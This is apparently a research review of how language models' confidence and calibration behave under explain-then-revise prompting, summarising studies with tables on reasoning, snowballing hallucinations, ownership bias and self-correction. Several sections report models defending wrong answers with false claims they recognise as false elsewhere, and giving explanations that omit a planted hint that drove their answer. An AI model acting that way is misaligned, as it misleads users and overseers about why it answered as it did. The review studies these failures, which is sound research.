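A list of true facts can still leave out a step, and Lathkar (2026) argues in *Anchored Confabulation* that partial evidence can make a model more confident in wrong answers before fuller evidence corrects them. In this account, the model anchors on one confirmed fact, then fills in the remaining steps from memory and writes them fluently, whether or not they are right.

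The main experiment used 160 three-step questions from the MuSiQue benchmark. Such a question might ask for the population of the town where a film's director was born, which requires finding the director, then the town, then the population. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received each question with retrieved passages and the correct answers to none, one, two or all three of the steps.

Lathkar measured the result with a score called PHC, which compares questions on which a stronger search system beat the model's original answer with questions on which it did not. PHC works like AUROC, with 0.5 as chance, but a score above 0.5 means the model tends to sound more confident where its original answer was worse.

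| Correct step answers supplied | PHC, with passages | PHC, without passages | PHC, with passages and another confidence measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 | 0.594 | 0.616 |
| 1 | 0.656 | 0.534 | 0.589 |
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.522 | 0.492 |
| 3 | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.551 |

The main result, in the first column of scores, is that PHC rises with one fact and then falls. The rise is weak evidence. It is only 0.043, about the standard error for a single score with 160 questions, and Lathkar tested each score against 0.5 but did not test the rise itself. The rise disappears without the passages, and also when a broader measure of confidence replaces the original one, which counted hedging phrases and specific names. With two-step and four-step questions, one fact slightly lowered PHC, although Lathkar's proposed rule predicts a rise for four steps.

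PHC also does not count confident errors. Lathkar grouped the questions by the answers the model gave without any extra facts and kept those groups throughout, so PHC could rise if one fact allowed the model to correct an answer and made it more confident. The fall at three facts is not surprising, since the answer to the third step is the answer to the whole question.

The column without passages is closest to the basic loop, which has no search tool. In that column, one correct fact lowered PHC. But Lathkar supplied that fact, whereas a model in the loop has to recall its own facts and may get them wrong.

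Lathkar also tested two changes to the prompt. One told the model how many facts it had and how many were missing, and asked it to express real uncertainty about the missing ones. PHC with one fact was 0.538, compared with 0.656 in the main experiment, but this test used GPT-4o and the main experiment used Claude Sonnet. The difference may come from the model, since GPT-4o had a PHC of only 0.527 on three-step questions in a separate test without these instructions. A user of the loop would also rarely know how many facts were missing.

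The other change asked GPT-4o to rate its confidence out of 5. With one fact, PHC was 0.564 when based on the answer's wording and 0.684 when based on the ratings. Lathkar treats the ratings as a better signal because software can learn to send highly rated answers for another search. The ratings were worse for a human reader because they tended to be higher where the original answer needed replacing.

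### Do true and complete notes solve the problem?

These studies suggest that extraction helps when the recalled facts are true and cover the question. Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of true facts by giving text-davinci-003 human-written facts for the StrategyQA questions. ECE, measured by token probability, fell from 0.255 to 0.148 without a reflection step and to 0.136 with one. The model's own facts had little effect without reflection, but with all of FaR's steps, ECE fell to 0.139 across both question sets, almost as low as with the human-written facts. Reasoning about the facts may therefore make up for some of their faults.

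The evidence that true facts improve accuracy is more consistent. Huang and colleagues replaced their small model's notes with notes from GPT-4 and from a larger Llama 3 model, and accuracy improved. That fits the finding in *Thinking to Recall* that hallucinated facts reduce accuracy.

The evidence on coverage is less direct. A short document is more likely to leave out a needed fact when a question requires several, as HotpotQA's questions do. The helpful document increased certain-but-wrong answers by 12, 9 and 18 points for the three models on HotpotQA, compared with 5, 6 and 3 points on Natural Questions. The larger increases on HotpotQA are consistent with gaps in the documents causing overconfidence. But the researchers did not check the documents, which may also have contained more false statements on the harder questions.

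Good notes also don't guarantee well-placed confidence. The knowledge prompt's notes raised text-davinci-003's accuracy by almost ten points, but the model's confidence separated right from wrong answers less well. FaR's expressions of concern were some indication that an answer was wrong, but they appeared in only 8.8% of answers, while 36% of answers were wrong.

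## Does explaining an answer lower the model's confidence or raise it?

People who try to explain how a device works usually become less sure that they understand it. Language models, by contrast, generally become more confident when they reason in writing before answering, and in the main study of this effect their confidence rose most on wrong answers. Researchers have much less evidence on what happens when a model explains an answer it has already given, as the loop's third step requires.

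### The illusion of explanatory depth

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported in 2002 that people overestimate how well they understand the workings of everyday things. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their experiment. Participants learned a 7-point scale and used it to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Participants rated their understanding lower after explaining than before.

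One possible reason is that people rarely have to explain such things, so they get little practice at judging what they know. They may also mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how its parts work. In an example from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone pairing a phone with a speaker asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves.

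In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) again found the illusion for devices, in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total.

The finding has held up less well in politics. In *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) reported that explaining a policy in detail lowered people's rated understanding and made their views more moderate. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated two of those experiments in three studies with 306, 405 and 343 participants, and none of the key effects was statistically significant. FORRT, a project that records replications, also lists a 2023 study by Walker and colleagues in which people took more extreme positions when they set out their understanding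 of a policy. Explaining a policy may therefore not change people's views, even if it makes them doubt their understanding.

The loop may also not have the same effect because the illusion is a change in how well people think they understand something, while overconfidence, as Körner and colleagues point out, is a gap between confidence and performance. Lowering people's ratings of their own understanding therefore does not necessarily improve discrimination.

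The illusion is also weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, than for mechanisms, and Körner and colleagues write that it does not apply to facts at all. Many of the questions people ask a chatbot are factual. In the experiments by Fernbach and colleagues, the effects appeared when people explained how a policy would work but not when they listed reasons for preferring it. The loop's explanation prompt tells the model to say whether each note supports the answer, which is closer to listing reasons.

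### Confidence after reasoning

*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers with reasoned ones on MMLU, a benchmark of more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One prompt required only the letter of the answer, and the other required the model to think through at least three steps before giving the letter. The researchers measured confidence as the token probability that the model assigned to the letter it chose. They tested five small open models, with 7 to 11 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All seven date from 2024 or earlier.

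Reasoning raised accuracy, and it raised average confidence in all seven models. Some of the extra confidence could reflect the extra right answers, since the models were more confident when they were right. But confidence also rose on wrong answers, and by more than on right ones. Part of this difference may be because right answers often had probabilities close to 1 already and so had less room to rise.

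The table gives the ECE for all the questions, then for only those on which the model chose the same letter under both prompts.

| Model | All: direct | All: reasoned | Same letter: direct | Same letter: reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
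| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The last two columns are more informative because accuracy is the same when the letter is the same, so only a change in confidence can change the ECE. The ECE rose for every model. Reasoned answers had probabilities bunched near 1, so the models were probably overconfident across the whole range. If so, average confidence would have risen by at least as much as the ECE, which is at least 2 points for GPT-4o and 15 points for the two Llama models.

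On the full set of questions, ECE fell for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, presumably because reasoning corrected enough of their answers to offset the added confidence. The Brier score, which reflects accuracy as well as calibration, improved for those two models and Gemma but got worse for the other four. So reasoning made some models' probabilities more useful overall, even though it made those models more confident in answers that had not changed.

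Reasoning helped least in subjects such as history and moral disputes. It barely changed accuracy in these subjects, and often lowered it, while confidence in wrong answers rose considerably.

### Why the probability rises

Once a model has written its reasoning, the probability of the final letter depends on that text as well as on the question. If the text favors option C, the letter C becomes a likely continuation whether or not the reasoning is sound. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is why explaining makes the model more confident, and point out that people also become more confident in an answer when they explain it. That finding is arguably a closer parallel to the explain-then-revise loop than the illusion of explanatory depth is, because it concerns confidence in an answer.

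Confidence can rise even when the reasoning does not support the answer. In one of their examples, the question was which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model wrote that all four were symptoms, including bradycardia (a slow heartbeat), and then chose bradycardia, the right answer. Its confidence was about 10 points higher than when it gave the same answer without reasoning. In another example, coherent but mistaken reasoning led to a wrong answer with a probability of 94%. Correct reasoning led to a probability of over 99%, so the probability still carried some information, but few readers would treat 94% as a warning.

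There is also a problem with what the number measures. Write *r* for the reasoning. The probability that a model will end up with answer *y* to question *x* is an average over everything it might have written on the way:

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*r* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *r*), summed over every possible *r*

The final token's probability in a single run is P(*y* | *x*, *r*), which depends on the one line of reasoning that the model happened to write. Suppose that a model's reasoning leads to Melbourne in six runs out of ten and to Canberra in the other four, and that the model gives its final answer a probability of 98% each time. Any single run would look almost certain, but repeated runs would show that the answer varies.

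### Can confidence still identify the errors?

A rise in confidence would matter less if the model were still more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, using AUROC to measure discrimination. Their first test used multiple-choice questions and token probability. The table gives their results for direct answers and for answers after a "step by step" prompt. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the options, so lower entropy means more confidence. ARC-Challenge is a set of science questions.

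| Model and questions | Accuracy | Entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.5% → 97.7% | 24.0 → 6.6 | 0.86 → 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 90.2% → 95.0% | 26.3 → 13.5 | 0.80 → 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 80.8% → 91.6% | 46.9 → 21.4 | 0.80 → 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.4% → 87.9% | 67.7 → 4.9 | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, CommonsenseQA | 59.3% → 72.4% | 82.6 → 5.5 | 0.73 → 0.68 |
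| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, MMLU | 54.6% → 77.4% | 80.7 → 10.6 | 0.72 → 0.64 |

In every row, the model with reasoning made fewer mistakes and was more confident, but it was worse at separating its remaining mistakes from its right answers. Reasoning therefore helps a reader who accepts every answer, but may not help one who checks only the low-confidence answers.

In the last row, reasoning cut the DeepSeek model's errors on MMLU from about 45 in 100 answers to about 23, so the number of overconfident errors would fall only if the share of errors with high confidence less than doubled. Cheng and colleagues do not report that share for MMLU. On ARC-Challenge, though, they found that the model's wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than its answers overall before reasoning, but about equally high probabilities afterwards.

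### Which warning signs weaken most

In their main experiment, which covered longer answers, Cheng and colleagues tested four models on three sets of factual questions and one set of news articles to summarize. They used three prompts that asked for reasoning, two ways of marking the answers, and eight methods of detecting hallucinations. They report that AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 combinations, or 57%.

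That percentage is slightly too low because it counts combinations with no reported results. The detailed results include stated confidence for only 54 of its 96 possible combinations, leaving out the DeepSeek model and the summaries. Without the missing combinations, AUROC fell in 440 of 726, or 61%. The breakdown by method is more useful than the total.

| Method | What it measures | AUROC fell in |
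|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The certainty the model reports when asked | 42 of 54 (78%) |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt version | The model's own judgment of whether its other sampled answers support this one | 68 of 96 (71%) |
| Sharpness | How concentrated the model's internal activity is as it chooses each token | 68 of 96 (71%) |
| Perplexity | Token probability across the answer | 64 of 96 (67%) |
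| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | Whether other sampled answers contradict this one | 56 of 96 (58%) |
| Hidden score | Variation in the model's internal states within one answer | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| EigenScore | How much the meaning varies across sampled answers | 48 of 96 (50%) |
| Attention score | How the model distributes its attention over the text | 41 of 96 (43%) |

Stated confidence, the measure that most users of the loop rely on, became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones more often than the other measures did. Averaged over the factual questions and both ways of marking, the step-by-step prompt lowered its AUROC from 0.70 to 0.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.63 to 0.56, little better than chance, for the 70-billion-parameter version. For Mistral 7B, AUROC rose slightly, from 0.60 to 0.61.

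Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods based on agreement between samples hold up best. The counts support this for EigenScore, which fell half the time. They support it less for the contradiction version of SelfCheckGPT, which fell more often than two of the methods based on internal states. The counts also don't measure how large each fall was.

One of their examples shows how repeated sampling can reveal doubt that a model's stated confidence no longer reflects. Asked for the actor Walter Matthau's first film, a model gave a wrong answer. After a prompt to break the question into smaller problems, it was still wrong, but it now said it was relying on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, and its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. When the researchers sampled the question repeatedly, the right answer, *The Kentuckian*, came up in 3 of 15 samples with one method and 1 of 20 with another.

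Reasoning did not always make answers more truthful, either. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it cut the DeepSeek model's truthfulness score from 56 to 21. Another language model scored the answers, so the size of the drop is less certain than it would be on a multiple-choice test.

### The economics exam

In a 2026 experiment, *Wrong and More Confident* tested 38 newer models on 60 graduate microeconomics problems. Each problem came in two versions, one of which contained a red herring, a passage that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. The researcher gave the models each version with and without the added sentence "Provide a complete explanation." Every model answered all four combinations of each problem five times.

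| | No explanation requested | Explanation requested |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 55.2% right | 62.2% right |
| With red herring | 43.6% right | 49.1% right |

Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points on average, but the red herring reduced accuracy by about as much when the models explained their answers as when they did not.

The explanations also gave readers little sign that an answer was wrong. On problems with a red herring, a separate grading model judged that the answer followed from the reasoning in 84.6% of responses to the explanation prompt, but only 49.1% of responses were correct. A reader who checked only whether the answer followed from the reasoning would therefore have missed at least 35 wrong responses in every 100, or about 70% of all the wrong ones.

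The models were never asked how confident they were in an answer, although the title suggests that they became more confident. In a separate conversation, each model rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. Ratings were 0.18 points lower with the red herring, which was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.071). The ratings also predicted accuracy poorly. Accuracy on the original problems was 67% in the quarter that models rated easiest, 68% in the next quarter, 59% in the third and 38% in the hardest.

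The experiment also measured how often a model repeated the same answer over its five attempts, which comes closer to measuring confidence in an answer. On a scale where 1 means the answer never changed, asking for an explanation raised this score by 0.009, with a standard error of 0.007. So explanations made answers more accurate without making them detectably more consistent. This is more encouraging than the rise in token probability on MMLU. But the researcher set the models to vary their wording as little as possible, where the models allowed it, and agreement was already high, at least 0.86 in all four conditions.

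### Explaining an answer already given

In the two studies that measured confidence directly, by Fu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, the model reasoned before it answered, as it does before the second prediction in the loop. Their results suggest that the model will often be more confident in its second prediction than in its first, even if the answer is the same, as in run B of the earlier example.

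The match is not exact, because the loop's explanation comes after a first answer. The model may then build on an early mistake that it might have avoided by reasoning before answering. Researchers call this snowballing. The economics exam does not resolve this question, because its prompt allowed explanations either before or after the answer.

The closest evidence on explaining an answer comes from *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?*, and it is mixed. Asking for an explanation had no consistent effect on overconfidence in three older models but reduced it in GPT-4 on HotpotQA. Fact-and-Reflection prompting lowered expected calibration error (ECE), so more writing does not necessarily increase overconfidence.

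None of the three model studies ran a direct counterpart to Rozenblit and Keil's experiment, though it would be simple to do. The researcher would ask for the model's confidence in its first prediction, have it explain that prediction, and then ask for its confidence again before allowing any revision. Comparing the change on right and wrong answers would show whether, after the explanation, the model's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones or had only shifted on average.

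For someone using the loop now, agreement between the answers from complete runs, each starting again from the question, is a safer measure of confidence than token probability. Repeating only the last step is not enough, because every repeat would use the same explanation and repeat its mistakes. Five complete runs of the basic loop take 20 calls to the model. Token probability is also not always available. Microsoft's documentation, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident*, lists it as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models.

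## Does the explanation test the first answer or defend it?

When a model explains its answer in the same conversation, it tends to defend that answer. In 2023, ChatGPT and GPT-4 supported wrong answers with false claims, many of which they rejected when asked about them separately. Models sometimes abandon wrong answers, mostly when the mistake is easy to check, and some recent reasoning models are less affected by wrong text in the context.

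### Why earlier text pulls on later text

In the documents a model learned from, later sentences mostly agree with earlier ones, so the model is usually more likely to agree with the preceding text than to contradict it. Training also leaves models poorly prepared for their own mistakes. In pretraining, the text before each token comes from a finished document, but in use it includes the model's own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

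*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured how a one-word answer affects a model's answer to the next question. Each conversation began with a yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, followed by a "Yes" or "No" inserted as the model's own answer. The model then answered a different question, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. Only the inserted word varied, so any change in the second answer came from it. The second answers shifted in all 22 open models, and removing one pattern of internal activity left at most 17% of the effect. However, the main prompt told the model to answer as a survey respondent, and some consistency is reasonable when one person answers both questions.

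A complete wrong solution can do much more damage. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models hard problems with and without a wrong solution from a pool of open models. When they included one, they told the models to check it before writing their own. On ten competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5%. Labeling the solution as wrong did not generally restore accuracy. The strongest models lost far less on the same problems. GPT-5 fell from 88.8% to 88.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8%.

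Models also don't carry every mistake through to the final answer. For *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers inserted an error into reasoning that had led a model to the right answer, then had the model continue from the error. The model carried the error into a wrong answer in 27.8% of cases, corrected it in 26.9%, and reached the right answer without correcting it in 45.3%. Because the model had already solved each problem, it had the knowledge to recover. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that the reasoning model R1 recovered from such errors much better than the other models tested.

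### Snowballing

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, investigated whether models support wrong answers with claims they can recognize as false. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, designed so that a wrong answer would need a specific false claim to support it:

- Is this number prime? The answer is always yes, so a model that says no has to invent factors.
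- Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? The answer is always no, so a model that says yes has to name someone who did not.
- Does a series of flights connect these two cities, given a list of 12 flights? The answer is always no, so a model that says yes has to include a flight that does not exist or does not connect.

GPT-4's first token was "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT's was 98.40%. In those replies, the model had to reach its answer within the computation for a single token. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is too little computation for problems that take several sequential steps, such as testing for primes or tracing a route. The first word is then often a guess, and the rest of the reply has to fit it.

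In one example, GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no. They call this kind of false claim a snowballed hallucination.

| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | Supporting claim recognized as false | GPT-4: wrong answers | Supporting claim recognized as false |
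|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 410 | 396 | 442 | 417 |
| Primes | 339 | 125 | 374 | 346 |
| Senators | 153 | 98 | 435 | 323 |

Across the three sets, ChatGPT recognized an average of 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 recognized 87%. (The paper prints 68.6% for ChatGPT on the senator set, but the counts are 98 of 153, or 64%, which lowers ChatGPT's average to 66%.) In the conference version, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added Llama 2 70B, which recognized 94%.

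These rates may be somewhat too high. Recognizing a false claim generally meant answering "No" to a question about it, and the 2023 paper reports no matching test with true claims. A model that tended to answer "No" could therefore score well without being able to tell false claims from true ones. ChatGPT also failed to recognize most of the false factors it had given for primes, so most of its errors there were not claims it could otherwise identify as false.

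Prompting the models to reason before answering, with "Let's think step by step", cut GPT-4's average error rate from 83.4% to 3.9% and ChatGPT's from 60.1% to 9.4%. GPT-4's snowballed answers, which contained a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately, fell from 1,086 to 55, but they still made up nearly all of its 58 remaining mistakes.

Many current models reason before they answer, so they are less likely to commit to an answer in the first word. The explain-then-revise loop can bring back this early commitment because it asks for a one-line answer before the explanation. If that first answer is wrong, the explanation may include false claims that the model could have rejected, and those claims then become part of the context for the second answer.

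The loop has two advantages over the replies in the snowballing experiment. The model writes notes before it commits to an answer, and it must look for contradictions as well as support when it explains that answer. Zhang and colleagues tested neither. In their experiment, asking about the claim in a new session, without the first answer, worked. Some revision prompts similarly have the model answer verification questions separately.

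### Replacing the first wrong fact

Snowballing may occur because the model has learned the correct fact but sticks to its first answer, or because it has not learned the fact and elaborates on whatever it generated first. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations by changing the first wrong fact and letting the model continue.

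Three models answered 200 questions from SimpleQA. Of the 600 answers, 128 stated a wrong fact and then built at least one claim on it. The researchers removed 17 in which the model hedged or refused, which left 111. The smallest model, ALLaM-2-7B, wrote 72 of these, Qwen3.6-27B wrote 21 and GPT-OSS-120B wrote 18. The experiment had four conditions:

- A: the original answer
- B: the original text up to the wrong fact, then the correct fact, with the model writing the rest
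- C: the question asked afresh, with no earlier answer
- D: the same as B, but with a different wrong fact

Two annotators, who did not know which condition they were scoring, counted the later claims that the reference contradicted or did not support. The researchers had fixed three hypotheses before scoring began.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The correct fact lowers the share of answers with a later error by at least 20 points | The share fell from 92.5% to 48.1% (106 answers) |
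| Where the correct fact removes every later error, the model gives the right answer when asked afresh | It did so in 1 of 50 cases |
| The correct fact leads to fewer later errors than a different wrong fact | 54.6% of answers had no later error with the correct fact and 60.8% with the wrong one (97 answers), not a significant difference |

Only the first hypothesis held. When answering afresh, the models got just 2 of the 111 items right, so their errors came from missing facts, not from commitment to the first answer. A new fact of either kind led to fewer false claims.

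The size of the drop is hard to interpret. Sadi and colleagues chose original answers that each contained a claim built on the mistake, but they did not select the new continuations this way, so some drop was likely whatever they inserted. They also note that some of the later claims may have been invented independently of the mistake, and that a new opening happened to produce them less often.

The questions in this study were about obscure facts, while the models in the snowballing experiment could often check the claims they made. An explanation can test a first answer only if the model has the knowledge needed to check it. On obscure questions, an explanation may also add false details to a correct answer, as happened in almost half of the continuations that began from the correct fact. None of the 111 original answers contained a self-correction.

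### Bias towards the model's own answers

Labeling a message as the user's or the model's can by itself change the model's confidence in the answer it contains. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, 2026) gave six open models answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They showed the same answer either as the model's own message or as part of the user's, then asked how confident the model was in it. They later ran the test on GPT-5.2.

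The table shows how much higher confidence and ECE were when the answer appeared as the model's own. Confidence is in percentage points.

| Measure of confidence | Open models: confidence | Open models: ECE | GPT-5.2: confidence | GPT-5.2: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +15.8 | +0.098 | +7.6 | +0.077 |
| Stated percentage | +18.1 | +0.179 | +11.2 | +0.087 |
| Scale from "very low" to "very high" | +26.8 | +0.261 | +22.2 | +0.113 |

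Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias and suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a reason to believe it. If the models were mainly agreeing with the user, one would expect the opposite result.

Their remedy is to put the model's answer in the user's message when asking for confidence. A user of the loop could do this by copying the question and the prediction into a new conversation and asking how likely "the answer" is to be correct, without calling it the model's answer. This requires no training and doesn't change the answer. The reported calibration improvement of up to 26% refers to the ECE difference of 0.261 in the last row, or 26 percentage points.

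That figure probably overstates the benefit for the loop. On MMLU, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and the model would not have chosen many of them. Almost anything that lowers confidence improves calibration under those conditions. On three sets of questions without listed options, the average improvement in ECE ranged from 0.063 to 0.181, depending on the questions and the measure.

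The remedy also leaves a lot of overconfidence. A consistent model's confidence in four mutually exclusive options would add up to 100%. The total was between about 135% and 243% when the options were in the user's message, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it is unclear how much the change helps separate right answers from wrong ones. They did find that the bias was strongest in a group of wrong answers that had confidence near zero when presented as the user's and up to 60% when presented as the model's own.

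The label affects corrections as well as confidence. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. On average, 14 open models without extended reasoning reached the right answer 64.5% less often when the error was in their own reply. Some of these planted errors were as simple as an arithmetic slip. When Tsui instead took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Changing the label may make a model more likely to correct a mistake, but it doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks.

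A model is also less likely to change its first answer when it can see that answer. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked for a final choice. The first answer was either visible or replaced by "xx", and in some conditions the model also received advice supposedly from another model. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the condition with no advice, which is closest to explain-then-revise prompting, the model never changed a visible answer.

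The model was doing more than copying, however. In a separate test, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even and always displayed the wrong one as its first answer. The model switched to the correct one 74.5% of the time. It seems more likely to keep its first answer on a question like a city's latitude, where it cannot tell which option is right just by reading them.

### Answer first or reasoning first

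Xie (2024), in *Order Matters in Hallucination*, uses a question that many models got wrong in 2024, whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, to show the effect of answering before reasoning. Claude reasoned first and correctly chose 9.9 when asked in the ordinary way, but chose 9.11 when the prompt told it to answer first. In the explanation that followed, Claude wrote that 9.9 has more tenths and "appears larger", which was enough to show that its answer was wrong. It then compared the hundredths, rewrote 9.9 as 9.90, and still concluded that 9.11 was larger.

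Xie then compared the two orders on four sets of multiple-choice questions, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Reasoning first was more accurate in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, answering first was more accurate in 8, and one was a tie. On average, reasoning first was ahead by less than one point. On MMLU, reasoning first was more accurate with all four models, by 2 to 6 points.

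The order still affected many individual answers. The two orders led to the same answer between 66% and 90% of the time, depending on the model and questions. Some of the differences may be random, since Xie did not measure how often a model's answer changes when the order stays the same.

Two examples from Claude show why neither answering first nor reasoning first is always better. Asked whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize, Claude said no when it had to answer first. It then mentioned that the Nigerian writer Wole Soyinka won the literature prize in 1986, but defended its answer by saying that he won as an individual, not for his country. When it reasoned first, it used the same fact to reach the expected answer, yes. But answering first worked better when Claude was asked when to watch out for vampires. It correctly replied that vampires aren't real, whereas when it reasoned first, it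 went through vampire legends and answered "at night".

The gain was much larger in the snowballing experiment, probably because of the kind of question. A model has to work through several steps to find a route between cities, but it may be able to recall the answer to a multiple-choice question at once. Asking for a one-line first prediction is therefore riskiest on questions that need several steps.

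### Does the explanation describe what produced the answer?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the answer. An explanation written after the answer could be plausible but unrelated to the real cause.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested this by introducing a known influence on the model's answers. The model answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each with and without a sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. Eftekharizadeh then used a separate prompt, ending with "Because", to ask the model why it had chosen its answer.

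| Model | Increase in choosing the named wrong option | Explanations that mentioned the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |

Only 3.12% of Qwen3-8B's explanations stated that it had followed the expert when it had, compared with 16.7% when it had not. The 3.12% rate matters most, and it is lower than even the 6.43% for that model.

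These are small models, the researcher turned off their extended reasoning, and each explanation was at most 48 tokens long. Larger models with more room might mention the expert more often. An explanation that doesn't mention the expert's opinion may also still have drawn on it. Eftekharizadeh used three methods to look for this influence inside the three models in the table. None produced evidence that passed its control test, so the question remains open.

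In an explain-then-revise loop, the explanation may not reveal why the first answer was wrong. If a suggestion in the question led the model to its answer, the model is likely to give other reasons in its explanation, and a user who checks those reasons will not learn that the suggestion influenced the answer.

### What an unfaithful explanation can still expose

One reply is that the explanation doesn't have to be faithful, because the loop is meant to check whether the answer is right, not where it came from. A detailed argument for a wrong answer has to contain a false statement or a faulty step, which can be checked once the argument is written out. GPT-4's claim that 13 × 745 = 9677 may not reveal why it called the number composite, but the claim is easy to reject because the product must end in 5. Claude's explanations also contained evidence against its answers. Its defense of 9.11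 included the number 9.90, and its defense of "no" on Nigeria included a Nigerian laureate.

The reply is right about what an explanation can expose, but someone still has to notice the fault. In all three examples, the model wrote down the false claim or the contrary evidence and kept its answer. One way to check a claim is to ask the same model about it in a new session, if it has the relevant knowledge. A person or a search tool has to check obscure facts.

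A vague explanation contains much less that can be checked. If GPT-4 had said only that 9677 "has other factors", there would have been no multiplication to check. Asking for specific facts and steps therefore makes the explanation prompt a better test.

Finding a false claim in the explanation also does not show that the first answer is wrong. Showing that 13 × 745 is not 9677 removes the reason for calling 9677 composite, but it does not prove that 9677 is prime. In the experiment by Sadi and colleagues, false claims often followed correct facts too. A false supporting claim is a reason to lower confidence in the first answer and work through the question again, but not to switch automatically to the opposite answer.

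## Is the second answer better than the first when nothing new is learned?

In most tests of models released up to 2025, asking a model to reconsider without new information left accuracy about the same or lowered it. Several early reports of gains came from experiments that used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, or that started from a poor first prompt. Information theory does not rule out a gain, though, because a first answer may not use all the information stored in the model.

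### Early gains and hidden labels

In 2023, several methods seemed to show that models could correct themselves. Besides Self-Refine, the best known were RCI, in which a model criticizes and then improves its answer, and Reflexion, in which it reflects on a failed attempt before trying again. RCI's reported gains were about 7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and about 15% on the multiple-choice questions of CommonsenseQA.

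Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that both methods compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched. The model therefore could not change a right answer to a wrong one, so accuracy could not fall. They ran the methods again with and without this comparison, for up to two rounds. In each round, the model reviewed its answer, wrote feedback, and answered again.

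| Model and questions | First answer | After revision, with correct labels | After two rounds, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

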